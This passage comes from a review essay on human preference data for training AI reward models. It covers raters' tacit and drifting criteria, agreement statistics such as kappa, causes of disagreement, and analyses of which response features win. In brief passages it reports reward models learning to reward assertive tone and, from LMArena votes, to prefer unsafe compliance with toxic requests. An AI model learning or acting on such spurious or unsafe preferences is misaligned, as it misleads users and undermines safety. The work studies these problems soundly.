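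But someone can be right that they want factual answers and still not know what makes an answer seem factual. Consistent with this, the reasons participants gave for a choice were closely associated with how they perceived the response on the quality in question (standardised coefficient 0.55) and barely associated with the matching text feature (0.03) or with length (0.045).

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024) provides experimental evidence of the same gap. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write more and less assertive answers and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers judged assertive answers to be more accurate than they were. Presumably few of them would have listed an assertive tone among their criteria. They were trying to judge accuracy, a criterion anybody could state, but tone affected how accurate an answer seemed. A reward model trained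 on such judgments could learn to reward assertiveness even if every rater sincerely gave accuracy as the reason.

In the PRISM analysis, averages over many people might be easier to predict from than a count of words in a single response simply because they are less noisy. Chen and colleagues also built an intermediate measure by combining all twelve text features to match people's perceptions as closely as possible. Its figure of 0.42 fell between the other two but could not be clearly distinguished from either. The models' scores on the seven qualities were also highly correlated, at 0.92 on average, which makes it hard to tell the qualities apart. The researchers added the comparison of measures after writing their analysis plan, so it needs repeating on new data.

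The evidence on requests for shorter answers also has gaps. The software that detected these requests probably missed about four in five of them. The requests also showed no detectable link to the weight on length in the same conversation, where one might most expect one.

Knowing about individual raters also helped little in practice. A model that ignored who the rater was put two responses in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding a person's own feedback from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, the joint largest gain from any kind of personal information, whereas using a better general model raised it by 1.11 points. Participants seemed to differ consistently in how much they valued length, but six conversations were too few to estimate one person's taste with any precision.

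### Nine experts and their written criteria

PRISM participants were ordinary users who had only a short survey in which to describe their priorities. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts who write out their criteria at length do better. They studied nine experts, three from language-processing research and six from the IT industry. The experts first scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, using six dimensions such as technical validity and market size. They then completed a questionnaire about their professional background, how they scored each dimension, and why they would give particular scores to some example proposals.

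The researchers tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores. They used model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's parameters, usually to correct facts. In one version they supplied only the expert's background, and in another they added the expert's written criteria. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one and raised it for one. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points on average, and the largest fall was from 31.7% to 18.3%. When they also added the experts' explanations of the example proposals, the average fell further.

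Lin and colleagues' experiment can't establish that expert judgment is partly tacit, though they suggest it is and may be right. It had only nine experts and 438 test proposals in total, so the smaller falls could be due to chance. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have produced the sort of plausible theory that Nisbett and Wilson described. The editing technique may also work badly with long passages of general advice, whatever the advice says. A version with irrelevant text of the same length would have tested this, but the study didn't include one.

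Examples of the experts' decisions were more useful. When the researchers left the model unedited and put a few scored proposals in its prompt, it was more accurate for all nine experts than with no examples. For one expert, accuracy rose from 23% to 44%. Because the method also changed, this isn't a direct comparison of examples with criteria, but it shows that the same small model could pick up something about each expert from a few cases.

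### Criteria that change during grading

The experts in Lin and colleagues' study wrote their criteria too late to guide their scoring. Writing criteria first creates a different problem, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading.

The researchers watched nine software practitioners, all experienced with language models, use a tool for building automatic checks. In the default task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Participants chose or wrote criteria, marked the model's outputs as good or bad, and saw how well the automatic checks agreed with their marks.

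Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's outputs they wanted to require this only of most items. Another began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

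The hashtag rule also shows how a written criterion can hide a disagreement. One participant took "no hashtags" to mean that the model should not extract Nike at all, while another only wanted it to drop the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second participant. Their disagreement need not have involved a tacit standard in Polanyi's sense, since each could explain the rule once a case exposed the ambiguity.

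Drift matters for training data because a rater's early and late labels may follow different criteria. Trying to be consistent doesn't necessarily help. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to match their earlier marks, even though they didn't think it was. A reward model trained on those labels would learn a criterion the rater had already abandoned.

It is unclear whether criteria would settle with more practice. Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and Shankar and colleagues concede that an hour or two of grading might have been enough. They doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep arriving. They compare this to courts refining the law as new cases come up. Some raters also change their judgments over months, which may be slower drift or just noise.

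A more sceptical reading is that people anchor on whatever they happen to see. On this view, the participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule had lowered their standard to fit what the model could do, rather than discovered what they really wanted.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this reading. The researchers recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used services like theirs. Each participant read a prompt, such as a request for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. The participant then read three answers from different AI models and revised or added to the criteria.

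Some of the new criteria were responses to mistakes. After reading an answer that recommended certain diets, a dietitian added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. The dietitian probably already held this view but hadn't thought to write it down until an answer got it wrong. Anchoring seems an unlikely explanation, since the criterion goes against the output.

Other new criteria described what the answers already contained. One answer opened by saying whether a breakfast cereal was a good choice, and a dietitian then added a criterion that answers should say this right away. The experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting before seeing any answers. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 formatting criteria each and the teachers 1.8, and one dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods. Experts' and lay people's criteria also became more similar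 after both groups read the same answers.

Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is overfitting to the outputs. Their study can't separate the two, because everyone in a given field saw the same answers. A better test would show different answers to different groups and then ask everyone to grade a fresh set. The groups should largely agree on the fresh set if people were discovering criteria they already held, but each group should favour answers like the ones it saw first if people were overfitting. The researchers recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, then return to look for omissions and errors if resources allow. Keeping both versions would at least show which criteria came from the outputs.

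### Drawing out standards with concrete cases

If people recognise violations more easily than they state rules, researchers can use violations to elicit the rules. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Alignment*, did this with editors at a Nordic online encyclopedia that was developing a chatbot. At a first workshop, four senior editors discussed in general terms what they wanted. They had a sense of the right tone, but none of them could turn it into instructions for the chatbot.

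In the second workshop, held in spring 2026, four senior editors worked on actual text. Beforehand, each had edited three answers that the prototype had given to real users. They presented their edits to the group, which used them to draw up a list of values and rules. The editors then saw four answers that the researchers had deliberately made unsuitable, including one in the style of a popular-science storyteller and one in the style of social media, full of emojis. They had to justify every change by a rule on the list, or amend the list if no rule covered a change they thought necessary.

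The real answers led mostly to rules about content and structure. When one user asked about train times, for example, the chatbot gave a history of the stations before saying that it couldn't help. The editors wanted such answers to start with the conclusion. The unsuitable answers led to rules about tone. The editors thought these answers contained the right amount of information, but one said that "the tone is off somehow". Reactions like this led the group to rules against addressing readers directly, making assumptions about them and using figurative language. According to Enni and colleagues, the editors had not been able to put these limits into words before, although style had come up in both workshops.

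The final document has five values, such as not talking down to the reader, and twelve rules. This is good evidence that people can state more of a standard when they have cases in front of them than when they describe it from memory. It also suggests that people can state some criteria that seem tacit in a survey or a meeting. But the workshop involved four editors at one institution, and the researchers describe the result as an approximation that the editors should keep revising. The researchers did not test whether someone who had only the twelve rules would make the same edits to new answers.

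The rules also depend on which cases the editors saw. Tone had been a concern at the first workshop, so the researchers chose the unsuitable answers to test it, and the editors wrote rules about tone. They would have had no reason to write a rule about a quality that every answer already had.

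## Measurements of disagreement between raters and over time

If people work out their criteria partly from the cases they see, two raters with different experience may judge the same response differently, and one rater may judge it differently a week later. Such disagreements are easier to count than to explain, but a developer needs the explanation because it makes much more sense to discard a careless answer than a considered minority view.

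### Percentage agreement and chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of items to which two raters give the same label. It can mislead, because raters sometimes agree by chance, and they do so often when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater used the labels at their usual rates but without regard to the item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

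HealthBench, a test of AI systems' medical answers, provides an example. Physicians decided whether a response met a given criterion, such as seeking missing information. According to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, they disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and 77% of their verdicts were that the response met the criterion. Two physicians who said "met" 77% of the time at random would agree in $0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 65\%$ of cases, so

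$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

This is approximate because about 6% of cases had more than two physicians. If "met" and "not met" had been equally common, the same 77.5% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.55.

*PairPref* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time on one check of its test materials. Both chose one answer so often that chance alone predicted 97.77% agreement, which gives a kappa of −0.01. The annotators may have been competent, but these figures don't show whether they could recognise the rare exceptions.

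Ties also affect measured agreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In the rest, one person had a preference and the other called a tie.

### Agreement on different tasks

Weighted kappa counts close ratings on a scale as partial agreement, Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows missing ratings.

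*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied chat comparisons from MultiPref, in which four raters judged each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, which had three to five. *AttuneBench* (2026) had three people compare responses in emotional conversations. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation, taking over an hour per comparison. The experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) rated narrower qualities of emotional support, such as how soothing a reply was.

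| Task | Source | Agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies in emotional conversations | *AttuneBench* | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| Comparing chat responses, MultiPref | Zhang and colleagues | – | 0.27 |
| Comparing chat responses, HelpSteer2 | Zhang and colleagues | – | 0.39 |
| Judging medical answers by a criterion | Borgohain and Mariathas | 77.5% | about 0.36 |
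| Comparing research reports | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Comparing professional work | *GDPval* | 71% | – |
| Rating how soothing a reply is | *What Users Cannot See* | – | 0.80 |

These studies used different versions of the statistic, so small differences between rows mean little. Agreement on the research reports also varied by subject, and was 0.50 for law but 0.35 for the arts. Low agreement also occurs outside AI training. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people sorted texts into categories, and agreement averaged 0.61 in the more reliable half and 0.28 in the other.

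A model trained on the labels could exceed the 71.4% agreement that the study of research reports treats as a practical upper bound. Suppose that in every pair of reports, 83% of experts would favour the same one. Two random experts would agree $0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 72\%$ of the time, but a model that always picked the majority's choice would match 83% of individual choices. Like Goldberg's formulas, it would do better by being more consistent than the people it imitates. The study's model reached 65.7%, so it may have had more room to improve than the comparison with 71.4% suggests.

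### Four causes of disagreement

Raters may disagree because some are careless, the prompt is ambiguous, their standards differ, or they have no settled preference, and there is a different test for each cause.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Repeat some items, including easy ones | Raters contradict themselves even on easy items |
| Ambiguous prompt | Clarify the prompt and collect new labels | Agreement rises |
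| Different standards | Repeat items that divided the raters | Raters stand by their answers and still differ |
| No settled preference | Change the wording or the order of responses | Answers change, though easy items cause no trouble |

People often disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who had compared chatbot answers to their own questions judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, with 74% agreement where they had originally called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some of the mismatches may have been ties rather than reversals, since "about the same" was an option. Still, if two raters agreed on 68% of such pairs, a developer could not assume that they had different standards.

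In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. The researchers included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive annotators, and repeated other pairs after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, though that is a generous margin on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33. Each annotator seems to have consistently applied their own idea of what counts as the same meaning.

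Such differences can arise even when no rater is generally stricter than the others. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analysed survey answers that people gave on two occasions. Once the researchers had removed each question's average, 55% of the remaining variation came from people's lasting views on particular questions and only 6% from a lasting tendency to answer high or low. The other 39% was specific to one occasion. In HealthBench, too, physicians' general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 81.8% could not be attributed to the physician or the criterion alone. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of that 81.8% was lasting disagreement and how much was noise.

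Borgohain and Mariathas found evidence that unclear prompts cause disagreement. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of the cases where other physicians had already marked the prompt as lacking context or ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the prompt was clear but the medical evidence was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain just 3% of the variation in disagreement. But if clarification lowered the disagreement rate in the unclear cases to 13.2%, it would remove about three in ten of all the disagreements in this part of the data.

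*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) tested whether clarifying vague requests makes evaluators agree more. For a request such as a five-day itinerary for Switzerland, the researchers generated follow-up questions about details such as budget and companions, and gave evaluators a set of answers to those questions. The average share of evaluators who sided with the majority rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on which two models wrote the responses, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the models also saw the answers before responding, agreement rose by a statistically significant 9 points for one pair of models. Even this rise may not be due to clarification alone, because evaluators who saw the answers had to check each response against them one by one, and using a checklist can itself produce agreement.

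Raters clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs and noted every cause of disagreement that seemed to apply. Length was the most common (38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample), followed by formatting (20% and 32%). Underspecified prompts contributed to about a fifth of disagreements in each sample, and errors in a response to 14% and 24%. In 20% of the MultiPref sample, the disagreement concerned two different ways of refusing a request.

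The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes. Their evidence better supports ruling out mistakes than attributing the disagreements to preferences, because they inferred the causes from the text and did not retest the raters. Raters may disagree about a long and a short response because they have firm, opposite tastes, or because they would choose differently on another day. In PRISM, people's requests for shorter answers predict how they rate length, which suggests that at least some of these tastes last.

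### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that measuring preferences is a social science problem, and that developers should solve it before deciding how to combine raters' answers. They call an answer from a rater who has no opinion a *non-attitude*, and a preference formed on the spot a *constructed preference*. They also distinguish *measurement artefacts*, which come from the task, such as when a rater misunderstands the scale.

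Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a rater's answer stays the same when a developer repeats an item later, rewords it, or swaps the order of the responses, and whether the rater's answers to related items are consistent. They also propose interviews and statistical comparisons of how different groups respond to the same items, because the consistency checks would miss raters who each use "helpful" consistently but mean different things by it.

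The cheapest check repeats 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. Repeating 5% adds $250 to an example budget of $5,000. The next level adds reworded versions of 10–15% of items. The most thorough level retests 20–30% of items after a week or two and includes interviews, which roughly doubles the cost.

They applied the approach to existing data from PRISM and found 44 cases in which someone gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.

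Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common non-attitudes are. PRISM participants often scored several answers side by side, which may explain some of the inconsistency, since the same greeting might look better next to a poor answer than next to a good one.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words, yet people's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Not all the pairs are clearly equivalent. One version of a question about finding weaknesses in an app asks for "detailed steps", while the other adds "without exploiting them", so a rater could reasonably find one more harmful. For a pair of innocuous questions about Goldman Sachs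 executives, ratings differed that much in only 5% of cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But they measured inconsistency here by how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. Someone who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious prompts about self-harm could therefore count as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and filtering on this measure might remove a more permissive standard along with the noise.

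### Moral judgments over two weeks

In the largest of these retests, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order each time. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

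On average, people departed from their most common answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less so when the features were more evenly balanced. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 32% of the time. That is about the same rate as in the three-day retest of chat comparisons, although the questions have little in common.

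The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been tired.

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict the choices. They compared people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively stable with people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable. For neural networks trained on one person's data, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points.

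Part of this gap is unavoidable because no model can predict random answers, but steady randomness would not make a model worse over time. In the unstable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, which suggests that these people's way of choosing had changed, whether through reflection or fatigue. The researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons, although those reasons would have the weaknesses that Nisbett and Wilson described.

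### Majority votes and confident reward models

Developers who collect several labels per pair commonly keep only the majority choice, and some discard contested pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2, for example, left out pairs on which raters disagreed strongly.

Majority voting overstates the share of raters who hold the more common preference. If 70% of raters firmly prefer X and 30% firmly prefer Y, the majority among three random raters will favour X 78% of the time, which raises X's lead under the Bradley–Terry model from 0.85 to 1.29. Collecting one label per pair preserves the 70/30 ratio over a large dataset, but a single label cannot show that raters disagreed about that pair. With either method, the data do not show that the minority applied a different standard, and any minority labels that remain look like noise.

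In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty challenged the assumption that each item has one true label, and attributed disagreement to ambiguous content, vague guidelines and differences between annotators. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran argued in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022) that majority voting on subjective matters such as hate speech can discard systematic differences in people's values.

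Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5, and compared its scores for pairs of responses. When raters agreed that one response was better, the two scores differed by 1.57 points on average. When raters agreed on a tie, the difference was 0.86. When raters strongly favoured opposite responses, it was 1.34, closer to the figure for a clear win than to the figure for a tie. A policy trained on such scores would have nearly as strong an incentive to take one side of a real dispute as to choose a response that raters agree is better.

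Reward models trained on every individual label still could not distinguish pairs of responses that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues took one pair of each kind and checked whether the model gave the contested pair the smaller difference in score. All the ordinary reward models were right slightly less often than the 50% expected from guessing. Language-model judges declared a winner about as often when raters disagreed (74% of those MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

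### Alternatives to a single score

One alternative is to predict the spread of ratings. Zhang and colleagues adapted the distributional reward model of Siththaranjan and colleagues to learn from ties and the strength of each preference as well, and to account for raters' tendency to give similar responses similar scores. On MultiPref, their model picked out the contested pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary model and 54.9% for the earlier method. It predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary model. A model that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2 ratings reached 64.8%. These models could flag some pairs for special treatment, but they would miss many others.

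Davani and colleagues instead gave a classifier a separate output for each annotator, with most of the network shared. A developer can then see whether the same few annotators object to a certain kind of comment, and can decide later how to count their votes. The method needs many labels from each annotator and has no output for a new annotator. Individual tastes can also be hard to learn from limited data, as they were in PRISM.

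*Jury Learning* (2022), by Gordon, Lam and colleagues, describes a model that predicts how particular people would label an item. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, for example that half its members should belong to the group a comment targets, and the system draws matching jurors and reports their predicted verdict. The developer therefore has to decide openly whose standard counts, whereas under majority voting that depends on who signed up as a rater. If the model predicts the jurors' labels badly, the jury will only appear to represent their views.

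### Keeping disagreement or resolving it

The argument for resolving disagreement is strongest when raters have misunderstood the task or each other. In *COBIAS* (2024), annotators judged what could serve as context for sentences about stereotypes, and their agreement was at first −0.08. Interviews showed that two of them wanted realistic details, while a third accepted any linguistically correct wording. Agreement on new annotations was 0.71. The two figures come from different versions of kappa, and lopsided answers may have lowered the first, as in *PairPref*. Still, the annotators had plainly been answering different questions, and a model that preserved their disagreement would have reproduced this confusion about the task.

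Some disputes between raters also need a single answer. For example, if raters differ over how a chatbot should refuse a dangerous request, the developer may want it to refuse the same way every time, and can say so in the instructions.

But better instructions have limits. In HealthBench, the choice of criterion accounted for only 4–7% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting the worst criteria would probably leave most of it in place. When raters have firm, differing standards, an instruction produces agreement by requiring some of them to set theirs aside. Agreement would rise just as much if the instruction were wrong. For example, experts can agree closely on how soothing a reply is but disagree about whether the person needed soothing.

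Nobody can write the full instruction for a tacit standard, but a developer can still ask raters to judge contested items again. If raters stand by their answers after the developer has supplied any missing context, there is a good case for keeping their disagreement, even if none of them can explain it.

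## Analyses of preference data: which features the labels reward

A reward model learns from raters' choices, whatever the reasons behind them, so researchers can study the choices directly for features that predict which response won. Usually they pick a few features in advance, as Chen and colleagues did when they measured length and formatting in PRISM, but that only tests features somebody already suspected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a method that first finds and names recurring differences between responses, then checks which ones the raters favoured.

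### What a dataset can measure

A dataset can measure a preference only if the responses in a pair differ in the relevant way. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, no number of labels can show which values the raters prefer. Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed preferences, where a feature that varies within pairs also predicts the raters' choices.

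The way developers generate responses therefore limits what they can learn from raters. Raters for PRISM and for Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from many models and differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with a question, such as one about abortion. In Community Alignment, a single model, instructed to make the responses' values diverse, wrote four responses to each prompt. These are similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Developers can check for such differences before paying for labels.

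### From pairs of responses to named features

The method first turns each response into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one response's list from the other's represents how the two differ, but the individual numbers are not interpretable. To get more readable features, the method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns, without using the labels, to reconstruct the 1,536 numbers from 32 features, of which only about four are non-zero for a typical pair. Because so few are non-zero, the reconstruction is most accurate if each feature captures a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one response using emojis when the other doesn't.

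A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature has a large value and describes what sets the responses apart. To test the description, another model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these marks correlate with the feature's values. In an average dataset, about 20 of the 32 features pass. The mean correlation is only 0.33, so the descriptions match the features only roughly.

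Finally, a regression relates each feature to the labels:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ for the pair, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Including $\ell$ prevents a feature from getting credit just because longer responses tend to have more of it. Movva and colleagues convert $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate, which is how much more often a response is predicted to win when it has more of the feature than its rival.

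### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing prompts with a correct answer, such as maths questions. They also trained an ordinary reward model on the same labels to see how much the features miss. They compared the two by AUC, the probability that a model gives response A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

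| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | 32 features | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

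The features do nearly as well as the reward model on LMArena, a website (also known as Chatbot Arena) where users vote on chatbots' responses, but far worse on HH-RLHF. About 70% of the shortfall on HH-RLHF is present with the full embeddings, before the autoencoder simplifies them, so the shortfall does not show that HH-RLHF's raters had standards that are especially hard to put into words. The embeddings leave out the prompt, and adding information about how prompt and response interact raised the AUC for HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

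An earlier analysis of HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons suggests that named features can predict raters' choices much better. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive they were. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, while a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%. But GPT-4 had to rely heavily on its own judgment to apply a name like "truthful", so this result doesn't show that the 23 names fully describe the raters' standard.

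Similarly, the 67% average does not mean that the articulability gap is 33%. The predictions use the features' numerical values, and someone who had only the written descriptions would presumably predict less accurately.

### What the raters favoured

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
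| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Preferences for direct, on-topic answers and for structured formatting recurred across datasets. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some conflicted. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters overwhelmingly chose responses that complied with toxic requests over refusals, whereas HH-RLHF's raters favoured refusing violent or illegal requests. This difference may not reflect different values, because HH-RLHF's raters were asked to judge harmlessness in some comparisons, while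 LMArena's voters picked the response they preferred. Developers often combine such datasets, and the source of each label then becomes hidden context.

Even when a dataset shows a strong overall preference, a minority of annotators may not share it. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs when the other response used bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Annotators differed far more on this feature than on any other. Using 16 conversations from each person to adjust for it raised AUC by up to 1.1%, a modest gain, about the same as that from personal information in PRISM.

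### Features and reasons

All these figures are correlations. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any feature caused the raters' choices, and add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused those choices.

The correlation for sustainability probably arose because annotators rejected off-topic answers, not because they disliked environmental advice. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, for example, the rejected response put sustainability first and suggested renting or thrift shopping. Dislike of environmental advice is also a less likely explanation because 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their labels could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who asked about it.

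Movva and colleagues checked the features against 5,000 written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had given for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active for the pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The matching was lenient, because it counted a match even when the annotator liked something that the feature's description said was absent. The result still shows that the features tend to concern things annotators say they noticed. But if Nisbett and Wilson were right that people often explain their choices with plausible theories, a match can't prove that the feature was the reason for the choice.

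Some features are associated with winning even though hardly anyone would think of them as a reason to prefer a response. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, investigated why the phrase "rather than" was seven times as common in language-processing papers in 2026 as in 2019. In two human-labelled datasets, responses containing the phrase had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of winning, after adjustment for length. With labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the odds ratios were 0.99 and 1.09. The human raters may have liked something else about these responses. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that comparisons encourage the phrase because a rater rewards one neat contrast and doesn't see how tiresome the habit becomes over a whole text.

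However, a small advantage in the labels does not necessarily change the policy. Tülu 3, an open model trained on the GPT-4o labels, used the phrase no more often after preference training than before. Only tests on edited responses can show whether a reward model rewards the phrase itself.

Another approach is to ask the people making the choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not that the student chose alphabetically, but the Bradley–Terry model treats both explanations as equally plausible. The paper's method has a language model list reasons for choosing each option and condenses these into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. After each choice, participants see what the system has inferred about them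 and can correct it.

In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, a preference model restricted to these dimensions predicted new choices better than one restricted to random dimensions. Participants' corrections could improve the predictions further, which suggests that they had some insight into their choices. It is less clear how well this would work for chatbots, because fifteen dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation among chatbot responses, while the lists for dilemmas, films and wines captured 14–17%.

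Changing the labels provides causal evidence about the reward model, but not about the raters. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, was 46.2%, up from 8.9% with the original labels. The original score was well below the 25% expected from guessing, so those labels had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on other subjects, such as maths and following instructions, did not change significantly.

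### Compressing labels into principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat the explanation of preference data as a problem of compression. Constitutional training starts with principles and produces judgments. Their method (ICAI) starts with judgments and looks for the principles that would best reproduce them:

$$\max_c \; \text{agreement}(p_o, p_M(c)) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

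The original choices are $p_o$, and $p_M(c)$ are the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows the constitution $c$. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match, and the constitution may contain at most $n$ principles. The search has five steps:

1. A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
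2. An algorithm groups similar principles together.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group and drops the rest.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, either voting for a response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
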